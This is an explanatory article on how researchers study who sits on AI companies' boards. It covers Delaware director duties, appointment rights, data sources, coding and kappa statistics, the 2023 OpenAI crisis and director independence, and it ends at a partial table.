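# Who sits on the boards of AI companies: how directors are studied, and what changes after a governance crisis show

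## What a board at an AI company does and who fills its seats

A board of directors has final legal authority over a corporation's management. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, boards choose the chief executive and approve the largest deals, and at OpenAI a committee of directors can stop the release of a model. Researchers who study board composition record who holds the seats on a given date and each director's occupation, expertise and outside ties. Interest in AI companies' boards grew after November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within a week.

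### What directors can and cannot do

Delaware law governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, as it does a large share of big American companies. Under the *Directors and Officers* subchapter of the Delaware Code, a board either manages the company's business itself or directs the people who do. Nearly all boards of any size direct others, meeting several times a year while executives run the company in between. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a law-journal study of AI startups, describes the usual work of a startup's board as hiring and firing senior managers, approving pay, stock options and budgets, and advising on long-range choices such as a sale. Delaware courts also expect directors to oversee risk by making a good-faith effort to set up a way for reports of serious dangers to reach them, and by responding to warnings.

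Directors hold these powers only as a group, so one director acting alone cannot dismiss an executive. Unless a company's own rules require more, more than half of the board must attend a meeting, and a majority of those present must approve a decision. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can pass a motion, so a single new director can change the outcome. The board can also act without meeting if every director consents in writing.

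A board generally needs a shareholder vote to merge the company or change its corporate charter (the company's founding document). Directors may not secretly use their position to enrich themselves, but a company can do business with one of its own directors. The Delaware Code protects that director from a lawsuit over the conflict of interest if informed directors with no stake in the deal approve it, if shareholders with no stake approve it, or if the terms are fair.

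The same law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers or from carefully chosen experts. Few directors of AI companies can test a model themselves, so what they know about its dangers comes mostly from the staff of the company that wants to sell it.

### Whom directors serve

A director is a fiduciary, someone who holds power for another's benefit. The company's legal form determines whom the director must serve, and AI companies use three forms.

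Directors of an ordinary company must serve its shareholders. They may weigh the interests of employees, customers or the public only as far as doing so also benefits shareholders financially, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). This duty constrains directors most when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that, in Gadinis's view, turning it down would have breached their duties, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. Directors have much more discretion in day-to-day decisions. A board that delays a risky model can usually argue that a disaster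 would cost shareholders more than the delay, and courts seldom second-guess that kind of judgment.

A nonprofit has no shareholders to serve. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, agreed to terms with California when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit itself, to its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and to the public as its beneficiary. The state's attorney general supervises charities and can enforce such duties.

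A public benefit corporation (PBC) falls between these two. It is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI Group, which the OpenAI Foundation oversees. The *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter of the Delaware Code requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit, but it does not specify how much weight each should get. A director meets this low bar if the decision is informed, disinterested, and one that some person of sound judgment would approve.

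Enforcement is also weak. Directors of a PBC owe no duty to the outsiders whom the public benefit is meant to help, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic has betrayed its purpose cannot sue on that ground. Only shareholders can, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The blogger jeanne-s (2026) objects that this leaves enforcement to the people with the strongest financial reasons not to use it. The objection is weaker for a listed company, because a charity or a determined individual could hold $2 million in shares, whereas 2% of a company worth $1 trillion is $20 billion. Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

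Courts have had little chance to say what the balancing duty requires. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a ruling of 29 July 2026. A private PBC had raised money from two existing investors on terms that could lift their holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the deal. The judge dismissed the claims and held that directors of a PBC, unlike those of an ordinary company, cannot aim only for the best price for shareholders when they sell control. The ruling gives directors a good deal of freedom, but these shareholders complained mainly about money, and a suit over a neglected public benefit might go differently.

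Unlike directors of a standard PBC, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security, according to the agreement with the California Attorney General. On paper, this is stricter than the ordinary balancing rule, which allows Anthropic's directors to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require it. How much the requirement restrains OpenAI Group's directors depends on how they interpret the mission, since a director could sincerely believe that a fast release benefits humanity most.

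### Four ways to fill a seat

An appointment right is the legal power to fill or empty a particular board seat. Shareholders as a body are the most familiar holders of this right. They elect directors at an annual meeting and can usually remove them by majority vote, but the sitting board tends to nominate the candidates, and most elections have no more candidates than seats.

A charter can also reserve seats for the holders of one class of shares, who then elect their own directors. Nobody else can vote those directors out without cause. Venture capital firms rely on this arrangement. Fan and Nguyen explain that investing in a startup is highly risky and that a board seat is one way to reduce the risk.

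An outside body, such as a trust or a nonprofit, can hold the right to appoint directors instead. Under Delaware law, this right usually comes from a special class of shares, as an investor's does, but the holder wants different things from the company.

Sitting directors can also choose their own successors, as is common in nonprofits. A December 2015 certificate in OpenAI's registration papers (OpenAI, 2017) set it up as a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders to elect directors, and the nonprofit's directors have picked new members themselves.

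Six companies account for most of the discussion of AI boards in the United States:

- OpenAI: the OpenAI Foundation's board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them, a condition that Delaware's attorney general also secured, according to Delaware News (2025).
- Anthropic: the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors, and the founders control the vote on the rest.
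- Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind: shareholders elect the board, but the founders' shares carry extra votes.
- Meta: shareholders elect the board, and the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the shares with extra votes.
- Microsoft: shareholders elect the board, with one vote for each share.
- SpaceX, which absorbed Musk's company xAI in February 2026: Musk controls the election of every director.

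Unequal voting shares are common among large American technology companies, including Alphabet and Meta, though The Next Web (2026) judged SpaceX's version more extreme than most. Axios reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) that Musk held 85.1% of the votes before SpaceX offered shares to the public. The holders of SpaceX's Class B shares, most of which belong to Musk, also elect a majority of the board on their own, according to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected in its *Letter to SpaceX* (2026) that this right would last as long as a single Class B share existed. It argued that control over the board should be in proportion to ownership.

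Anthropic's arrangement looks similar in form, but a very different body holds the power to choose most directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's Class T shares carry the right to elect most of the directors but no right to any profit. For the remaining seats, a company owned by the founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes. Public shareholders therefore cannot fill any seat against the wishes of both the trust and the founders. The difficulty at OpenAI is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, so they are largely appointing themselves.

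### Independence, committees, observers and crises

An independent director has no job at the company and no tie to it that would bias judgment. It is hard to decide which ties count and who should make that decision. OpenAI promised California that independent directors would form a majority of OpenAI Group's board, but the board itself determines whether a director's relationships could compromise his or her judgment. Legal tests are also narrower than the ones researchers use. If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's criteria for independence, Delaware courts presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which he or she is not a party. Overturning the presumption takes specific and substantial facts. It is not enough by itself to show that the director owes the seat to someone with a stake in the deal, though a researcher might well want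 to count that as a tie.

A board committee is a group of directors to which the board delegates part of its work, such as auditing the accounts or setting executives' pay. Under Delaware law a committee can have a single member and can exercise nearly all of the board's powers, though it cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that require a shareholder vote. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. The directors set out its authority by written consent in September 2024, and the agreement with California confirms that it can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Research on safety at OpenAI therefore has to examine who sits on this committee as well as on the two boards.

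A board observer attends meetings and receives the papers but has no vote. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee has this role at OpenAI Group. The agreement names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, as chair and bars the chair from being a director of OpenAI Group, but lets the chair attend all of its board and committee meetings. An observer can learn what the directors know and argue with them, so a list of directors leaves out some of the people who can influence a board.

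A governance crisis is a public conflict or failure that puts in doubt who runs a company or whether its board can oversee it. Altman's dismissal is the best-known case at an AI company. Researchers are interested in crises because they often bring in several new directors at once, which lets researchers compare the board before and after.

### The question and why it is hard to answer

The research questions are which attributes of directors matter, how outsiders can measure them, and what a change in them reveals about control over safety decisions. A safety decision here means a decision, based on a model's risks, to train, release, restrict, delay or withdraw it, or to change the rules for doing so.

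How much control an AI company's board has in practice is contested, because legal authority does not guarantee it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that authority and control have already separated. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to limit the influence of profit-seeking shareholders, but the chapter argues that greater pressure comes from "superstakeholders": employees with stock and big technology companies that supply money and computing power. An AI company can hardly function without them, and they all stand to gain a great deal if it makes large profits. On this view, Altman returned to OpenAI because Microsoft and the staff wanted him back, whatever the nonprofit's directors had the right to decide. If that is correct, a study that records only who sits on the board will miss much of what determines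 safety decisions. Board seats still matter, because directors had to agree to the terms of Altman's return and directors decide how much pressure they are willing to bear.

Any of this is difficult to test with so few cases. Six companies with perhaps a dozen directors each provide only about 70 people to compare, and the companies differ in size, legal form and ownership as well as in their directors. One resignation can also change the percentages sharply on a small board. If one of two directors with a background in AI safety leaves a board of eight, the share falls from 25% to 14%, though the director may have left only to take a new job.

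Board records are also mostly closed. A Delaware company must have an officer who records what happens at board meetings, but it doesn't have to publish the minutes, so an outsider may know who every director is without knowing how any of them voted on a model's release. Fan and Nguyen point out that what happened at OpenAI in 2023 would normally have stayed out of public view. Companies with listed shares have to disclose who their directors are and how they got their seats. Anthropic and SpaceX filed their first public registration statements only in 2026, so for earlier years researchers have to work out who sat on their boards from announcements, press reports and court papers.

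## Turning directors' careers into data

A dataset on a board is a table with one row for each director and columns for dates of service, earlier jobs and ties to other organisations. Even the names and dates can be hard to find. OpenAI's nonprofit has changed directors many times since 2015 and did not announce every change, so researchers have to combine several kinds of record to work out who sat on its board on a particular day.

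### Where the names come from

American nonprofits file a return called Form 990 with the IRS, the US tax authority, every year, and the public can read it. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page draws on OpenAI's returns from 2016 to 2024. The form is a poor guide to who sat on a board on any given day, because the IRS tells nonprofits to list everyone who was a director at any time in the year, even if they left before it ended. OpenAI's return for 2021 therefore names ten directors but reports a board of eight. Its return for 2023, which Lucidodata has a copy of, lists directors from before and after the crisis together.

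OpenAI has also named fewer directors in its returns than it counted. Fan and Nguyen found that it reported eight members for 2017 but named six, and reported eight for 2018 but named seven. The director missing for 2018 is probably Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, whose LinkedIn profile lists him as joining in March of that year.

Nonprofits also report on Form 990 how many of their directors are independent, but these counts are less reliable than the names. The IRS expects only a "reasonable effort" to determine independence, such as a yearly questionnaire. For 2020, OpenAI reported four independent directors out of eight, whereas Fan and Nguyen count five. The returns also come late. Fortune (2024) reported on OpenAI's 2023 return a year after the crisis, and Altman signed the company's *Form 990* (2025) for 2024 on 17 November 2025. For-profit companies don't file the form,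 so it provides no data on Anthropic or xAI.

A certificate of incorporation sets out a company's legal form and often which class of shares elects which directors. That makes it the best source on appointment rights, but it is a poor source for the names of current directors, because a company doesn't have to amend it when a director resigns.

Stock-market filings contain the most detail. Since 2010 a US rule, Item 401(e) of Regulation S-K, has required listed companies to explain what experience or skills led them to choose each director, though the company decides which parts of a career to mention. The rule covers registration statements and yearly filings, but not those of most foreign companies.

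Company announcements usually give an exact date, but companies are more likely to announce arrivals than departures. OpenAI publicised the appointments of Will Hurd and Helen Toner in 2021 but issued no statement when Holden Karnofsky, the founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, left that autumn. News reports can add mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation announced him as a director of the Foundation but only a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group, so a dataset built from the news report would wrongly list him as a voting director of both.

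Archived web pages can fill some of these gaps. The day after Altman's dismissal, the blogger John Loeber used the Internet Archive and the tax returns to reconstruct the board's history in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. He found that Karnofsky's name disappeared from OpenAI's website between October and November 2021, which gives a range of dates for his departure. The pages can also contradict each other. On 11 March 2019, OpenAI published a blog post that listed Shivon Zilis as a director but not Sue Yoon, and a new homepage that listed Yoon but not Zilis. The 2019 tax return matches the homepage, and Zilis first appears in the 2020 return. A careful researcher would record her starting date as a range, from March 2019 to the end of 2020, and note the conflict.

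### A director on a date, or a seat over time

The researcher then has to decide what each row represents. The simplest choice is one director on one date. This makes two boards easy to compare, but the result depends on the dates chosen. OpenAI had nine directors at the end of 2022. Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had left by the following July, and nobody replaced them. Toner and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, therefore together made up 33% of the board, up from 22%.

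Another option is to follow each seat over time, recording who held it, who appointed them and who came next. This suits questions about control, but it often takes guesswork because a nonprofit's seats usually have no labels. Loeber concluded that Toner had taken over Karnofsky's seat, since she had worked at Open Philanthropy and arrived as he was leaving. A commenter on his post objected that Open Philanthropy's claim to a seat had lasted only three years and had long since expired, so Karnofsky could have suggested Toner but not appointed her. The two accounts agree on every name but disagree about who held the right to appoint, which is the most important column for a study of control.

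### Coding rules

Researchers use coding rules to sort directors' careers into categories. "Safety background," for example, means substantial past work on the risks of advanced AI, and the rule has to define "substantial" clearly enough for someone outside the study to apply it. A narrow rule might count only people who have done paid work mainly on those risks, while a wider one might also count unpaid posts, such as a seat on the advisory board of a research group in the field.

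The rule should also specify in advance that only work done before the date in question counts. Otherwise, a director who took up the subject later would make the earlier board look more expert than it was. The rule should include a code for "unknown", because a short official biography that doesn't mention AI safety is weak evidence that the person never worked on it.

*Director Skill Sets* (Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren, 2018) is the best-known attempt to code directors' skills on a large scale. It uses the explanations that companies give under Regulation S-K and covers 1,031 American companies from 2010 to 2013. The sample has 29,209 rows, one for each director in each year, but only 8,990 people, so the rows are far from independent.

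The researchers sorted skills into 20 categories. Eleven are fields of expertise: finance and accounting, legal, scientific, technology, manufacturing, marketing, risk management, sustainability, governance, compensation (executives' pay) and strategic planning. Seven describe where a director gained experience: academic, entrepreneurial, international, government and policy, "company business" (the company's own industry), outside executive (a senior job elsewhere) and outside board (a seat on another board). The last two are leadership and management. A research assistant first coded 13,862 descriptions from 2010 by hand. The researchers then built a dictionary of the most common words and phrases for each skill, compared its results with the hand coding, revised it and ran it on all four years. They credited a director with a skill if any of its keywords appeared in the company's description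 of that director. Directors who work at the company automatically got "company business".

The average director had about three skills. Every board had someone with finance and accounting skills and 89.5% had someone with management skills, but only 34% had legal skills and 27.6% risk management skills. Fewer than one in ten boards had a scientific expert. Boards differed mainly in how many different skills they had, which accounted for about 53.5% of the variation.

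Adams and colleagues then compared skills with Tobin's Q, roughly the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets. Companies whose boards had about three more skills than average had a Q about 2.4% lower. To find out why, they used the Blau index to measure how widely each board's skills were spread. The index is 1 − Σp², where p is each category's share of all the skills on the board. A high score means the directors have little in common, and companies with high scores also tended to have a lower Q. The researchers think such directors find it harder to understand each other. When they tried to isolate cause and effect, they estimated a 32% reduction in Q, which they called "clearly too large", so it is safer to treat the link as a correlation.

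They also found that directors with skills nobody else shared were more likely to leave if the board's members had little in common overall. This could be a problem for a lone safety expert on a board of executives and investors. Tobin's Q measures what a company is worth to investors, so a director who persuaded the board to delay a profitable but dangerous model might look like a bad appointment by that standard.

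The 20 categories don't work well for AI companies. The dictionary lists "safety" under sustainability, next to "environmental". When Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board, OpenAI (2024) described him as a professor of computer science who works mainly on AI safety, and as a valuable addition to its governance. The dictionary's keywords would credit him with academic, governance and sustainability skills but no scientific or technology skills. A study of AI boards needs a separate category for work on AI risks and a person to read the biographies.

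Hand coding can also produce quite different numbers. In an earlier draft, Adams and colleagues coded 833 companies in 2010 entirely by hand. There, 62% of boards had management skills, compared with 89.5% in the final paper, and 74% had outside board experience, compared with 50.4%. The samples differ somewhat, but probably not by enough to explain gaps this large.

The researchers also checked one skill against BoardEx, a commercial database of directors' careers. Companies credited 1,332 directors with international skills, and BoardEx had a record of foreign study, work or board service for 747 of them. In the other cases the researchers examined, the company meant something BoardEx doesn't record, such as helping a business expand abroad. BoardEx showed international experience for 2,110 directors, but companies didn't mention it for 1,363 of them. A company's description mostly shows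 what it wanted from a director. A director's full career is a better guide to safety background, because an AI company may have reasons to play that background up or down.

### A worked example: OpenAI's two boards

A researcher might want to compare OpenAI's board on 16 November 2023, the day before Altman's dismissal, with its board in March 2024. In its statement on the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) named four remaining directors: Toner, McCauley, the company's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, were also on the board the day before, which makes six. This count is worth checking against more than one source, because Fan and Nguyen name all six in their introduction but omit Brockman from a later list. A coder who relied on that list would record only five directors.

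In March 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that Altman was rejoining the board and that three new directors were joining it: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The four joined the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, the software executive Bret Taylor and D'Angelo, making a board of seven. Altman and D'Angelo are on both lists, so 11 people held the 13 seats.

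Toner worked on AI policy at a Georgetown University research centre and joined OpenAI's board with a stated focus on safety and long-term risks. Sutskever was co-leading OpenAI's superalignment team, set up in mid-2023 to study how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Both have a safety background under the narrow rule. McCauley qualifies only under the wide rule, as an adviser to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. None of the seven directors in March 2024 qualifies under either rule. A looser rule that counted Altman's frequent statements about the dangers of AI would include him on both boards.

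Ideally, two people code the directors separately, without discussing them, and then compare results. Suppose one coder marks Toner and Sutskever as having a safety background, and the other marks Toner, Sutskever and McCauley. They agree on 10 of the 11 people, or 91%. That sounds impressive, but most directors have no safety background, so two coders who marked names at random would also agree much of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

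κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder says yes. The first coder says yes to 2 of 11 people and the second to 3 of 11, so chance agreement is (2/11 × 3/11) + (9/11 × 8/11), or 0.64. Kappa is (0.91 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 0.74 when calculated from the unrounded values. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

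With so few people, kappa is unstable. If the second coder had left out Sutskever, the two would still agree on 82% of the directors, but kappa would drop to 0.39. A high kappa doesn't show that the coding is right, either, because two coders who read the same incomplete biography can make the same mistake.

Under the narrow rule, the number of directors with a safety background fell from two of six to none of seven. Under the wide rule, it fell from three of six to none of seven. One way to check whether chance could explain the drop is to assign the backgrounds at random to the 13 seats. There are 78 ways to place two backgrounds, and in 15 of them both land on the earlier board, a probability of 0.19. With three backgrounds, all land on the earlier board in 20 of 286 ways, a probability of 0.07. If the narrow rule also required at least a year of work on AI risks, Sutskever would probably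 not count, since his team was only a few months old. The one remaining background would land on the earlier board with a probability of 6/13, or 0.46.

None of these results meets the usual 0.05 standard for statistical significance. But random dealing is a poor model of how a board is formed, partly because it counts Altman and D'Angelo twice each. Dealing the backgrounds among the 11 people instead changes the probabilities to 6/55 (0.11) with two and 4/165 (0.02) with three. The result under the wide rule then becomes statistically significant, although neither board has changed.

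A bigger problem is that a board isn't a sample. The count is complete for both dates, so there is no sampling error to estimate. The new directors weren't chosen at random, and the four who left did so because of the same dispute, so their departures are closer to one event than to four. A low probability would rule out only chance, which was never a serious explanation. The researcher would do better to report the counts with the names and the rule, and look elsewhere for the reasons for the change.

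The result also depends heavily on the choice of the second date. By August 2024, Kolter and the retired general Paul Nakasone had joined, and the board had nine members. If that board is used for the comparison, the share of directors with a safety background on the narrow rule falls from a third to a ninth instead of to zero. The probability of a split among the 15 seats at least this favourable to the earlier board arising by chance is 0.34, or 0.14 on the wide rule. Coding Kolter as having a safety background is also open to argument. Much of his research is about making AI models hard to fool, and a rule limited to catastrophic risks might exclude him.

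### Interviews, court records and process tracing

Counts can't show why directors acted as they did. People who took part in Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, or who questioned those who did, have described motives other than slowing the company down. Someone who knew only that half of the directors had a safety background might conclude that this was their aim.

After the crisis, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The firm found that a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors led to his dismissal, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development did not. According to Gerut (2024), it also concluded that the directors had failed to foresee how much the dismissal would destabilise the company. It judged that the board had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did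 not require it.

The new directors had an interest in this outcome because they wanted to settle the matter and keep Altman. OpenAI published only a summary, along with Taylor's statement that the board unanimously backed Altman and Brockman. Toner had different interests, having voted for the dismissal and lost her seat. Yet according to Tech Monitor, she too denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI's work, and wrote that the issue was their ability to supervise the company. Accounts are more believable when people on opposite sides of a dispute agree, but both could still be wrong here, since Toner had reason to avoid looking like an ideologue and the new board had reason to reassure customers that OpenAI's products were safe.

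Interviews are especially useful for things that leave no written record, such as who suggested a candidate or which threat changed a director's mind. But people forget, and they tend to remember their own role too favorably. Those who agree to talk may also differ from those who refuse.

Court records can include private messages and testimony from witnesses who can be punished for lying under oath. But much of a court file is one side's argument. In his 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk alleged that Altman had handpicked a new board without expertise in AI governance. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, fallen out with its leaders and started a rival, xAI. A researcher can use the complaint as a list of claims to check, and should give more weight to documents written before anybody expected a lawsuit.

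Process tracing is a way of testing rival explanations of a single case against the sequence of events. The researcher works out what should have happened, and when, if each explanation were true, then looks for it. Some evidence is so basic to an explanation that its absence counts heavily against that explanation. Other evidence supports an explanation because it would be very surprising if the explanation were false.

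The directors may have agreed to bring Altman back because they gave in to pressure or because they learned something that cleared him. The dates fit pressure better. On 18 November, a day after the dismissal, news outlets reported that the directors wanted Altman back because of pressure from investors and employees. On 20 November, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman, and nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. OpenAI announced the agreement the next day. WilmerHale's review did not end until March 2024, more than three months after the agreement. The directors might have learned something in private before they agreed, but no sign of this has come out.

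The sequence also shows that the letter can't have been what first made the directors reconsider, because reports that they wanted Altman back came two days earlier. But it can't separate the letter's effect from that of Microsoft's offer, because both came on the same day and the employees cited Microsoft's promise of jobs in their threat to leave. Only the directors could say which mattered more to them, and their answers might differ.

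## Independence from managers, investors and rival companies

A director can be free of one interest and closely tied to another, so a dataset that codes directors simply as "independent" hides a good deal. Five kinds of independence matter at AI companies:

- From management: the director has no job at the company and doesn't depend on its executives for income.
- From investors: the director neither owns a large stake nor works for someone who does.
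- From customers and suppliers: the director has no interest in a business that buys the company's models or sells it computing power, data or services.
- From competitors: the director doesn't run, own or advise a rival.
- From the chief executive's friends: the director has no close personal tie to the chief executive.

### What the stock exchanges test

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE, 2026) requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. A company is exempt if one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. The board must decide that each independent director has no "material relationship" with the company, but some ties disqualify a director automatically. A director is not independent if, within the past three years, they worked for the company, a close relative was one of its executives, or the company paid them more than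 $120,000 in any 12-month period, not counting directors' fees.

The NYSE does not count directors as independent if they work for a customer or supplier whose yearly payments to or from the company recently exceeded $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater. Nasdaq, the other big American exchange, sets the limit at $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent?*. Percentage limits allow very large payments when the other business has very large revenue. If a cloud provider with $250 billion in revenue sold an AI company $5 billion of computing power a year, one of the provider's employees could still pass the NYSE's payment test. The board would then have to judge whether the relationship was material.

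Even a large shareholding does not disqualify a director from counting as independent under the NYSE's rules, because the NYSE is concerned with independence from management. A venture capitalist whose fund owns a tenth of an AI company could therefore qualify. The rule makes sense if the main worry is that executives will enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, since a large shareholder has a strong reason to stop them. It is poorly suited to safety decisions, because a large shareholder can lose a lot of money when a board holds back a model.

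The automatic tests also leave out most friendships and ties to rivals. Listed companies must disclose some business dealings with their directors' other firms, but as Meyer (2023) points out in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, they don't have to disclose a director's stake in a competitor. A director can also lose independence overnight, as the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar did when he moved into Anthropic's management. A dataset should therefore record independence by date.

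Researchers often use stricter definitions of independence. One common definition excludes anyone who has ever worked for the company, all its customers and suppliers, and anyone who holds a seat under a formal agreement with a large shareholder. A venture capitalist who holds a seat under such an agreement would not count as independent under this definition but could under the NYSE's.

### Friends of the chief executive

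Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, tested whether directors who pass the usual tests behave differently if they have a lot in common with the chief executive. They studied the 100 largest American companies on *Fortune* magazine's list from 1996 to 2005, a sample of 704 company-years. They looked for six kinds of tie:

- both had served in the military
- both had attended the same university and were born no more than three years apart
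- both came from the same region of the United States or the same foreign country
- both had studied the same subject
- both worked in the same industry
- both had close ties to the same third person on the board

A director with two or more of these ties counted as socially dependent. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards had a majority of independent directors. The figure fell to 62% when directors also had to be socially independent. At Cardinal Health, a medical supply company, ten of the 13 directors in 2000 were independent by the usual definition, but only five were by the stricter one. One of the other five came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job.

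The stricter definition also predicted pay better. After controlling for company size, past performance and other factors, Hwang and Kim found that chief executives' total pay did not differ significantly between boards that were independent by the usual definition and boards that were not. When a majority of directors were also socially independent, chief executives earned about $3.3 million less a year. Average pay was $12.8 million.

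The extra pay associated with social ties was followed by slightly worse profits. This counts against an explanation without favouritism, in which a company that is hard to run might need both a better-paid chief executive and friendlier advisers. The evidence on dismissals is weaker. Chief executives with socially dependent boards were somewhat less likely to leave (p = 0.09), but there was no clear evidence that they were less likely than others to lose their jobs after poor results (p = 0.18).

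In a larger study described by Knowledge at Wharton, David Larcker and colleagues traced connections among 22,074 directors at 3,114 companies. They found a similar pattern in pay, with chief executives earning more when they had links to their directors, even through friends of friends.

Hwang and Kim's method has weaknesses that matter for AI companies. Two people can share a region and a university subject without having met. The researchers also could not find birthplaces for about a third of the people or university subjects for about four in ten, and they counted missing information as no tie. An AI researcher who joined the board of a company run by another AI researcher could fail the independence test on subject and industry alone, so the expertise that a safety committee needs would count as evidence of friendship. A study of AI boards would do better to look for direct evidence,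 such as shared investments, earlier jobs together or testimony about a friendship.

### Interlocks and the law

Two companies have an interlock when the same person serves both. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American antitrust law, bars anyone from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) explains that the ban is meant to stop rivals from coordinating or swapping secrets before any harm occurs. The government therefore doesn't have to prove that an interlock reduced competition.

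The ban covers "any two corporations" that compete, according to the U.S. Code's *Interlocking directorates and officers*, so it can include startups, although Meyer reported that it applies only to companies with listed shares. The law exempts small companies and small overlaps. In January 2025, the ban did not apply if either company's competing sales were below about $4.9 million or below 2% of its total sales. The Federal Trade Commission raised the dollar limits in January 2026, according to the law firm Cadwalader's *FTC Announces 2026 Thresholds for Merger Control Filings under HSR Act* (2026). The percentage exception could help a large company with many other businesses, since a company with $250 billion in total sales could have almost $5 billion in competing sales and still be exempt.

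Investors can also connect rivals without sitting on both boards. Marc Andreessen was a director of Meta while his venture capital firm held investments in OpenAI, Mistral and Character AI, all of which competed with Meta. Two governance experts told Meyer that directors in this position should give up one of the roles. David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, replied that companies often invite these people because they know so much about the industry, and that the region has benefited from knowledge moving between firms. Such knowledge could spread a safety technique or help a rival catch up faster.

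### Microsoft's observer seat

In November 2023, soon after Altman's return, OpenAI announced a new three-member board and a non-voting seat for Microsoft at its meetings, VentureBeat reported. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, supplied it with computing power and sold its own AI assistants. Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft vice-president, took the seat. She could not vote on a model's release, but an observer can learn about a delay or a safety dispute before the public does, and Microsoft had the money and contracts to respond.

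Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft alleged that Microsoft did so after antitrust regulators began to investigate, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Musk argued that the seat and Reid Hoffman's earlier service on both companies' boards were illegal interlocks.

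The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission told the court, without taking a position on the facts, that an observer can count as a director in some circumstances. Otherwise a company could get around the ban by sending someone with a different title. They also argued that a resignation doesn't automatically end a claim, because the company may still have the secrets its representative learned.

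The judge refused Musk's request for an injunction in March 2025. She dismissed his claims in May 2026 after a jury found he had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Neither decision settled whether a company can lawfully have an observer on a competitor's board.

### Five directors with outside ties

The table codes five OpenAI directors for each kind of independence. "Unknown" means that the published accounts used here don't settle the matter.

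| Director and date | Management | Investors | Customers and suppliers | Competitors | Chief executive's friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo, November 2023 | Yes | Unknown | No | No | Unknown |
| Reid Hoffman, early 2023 | Yes | No | No | No | Unknown |
| Shivon Zilis, March 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | No |
| Bret Taylor, 2024 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | In part | Unknown |
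| Zico Kolter, 2024 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |

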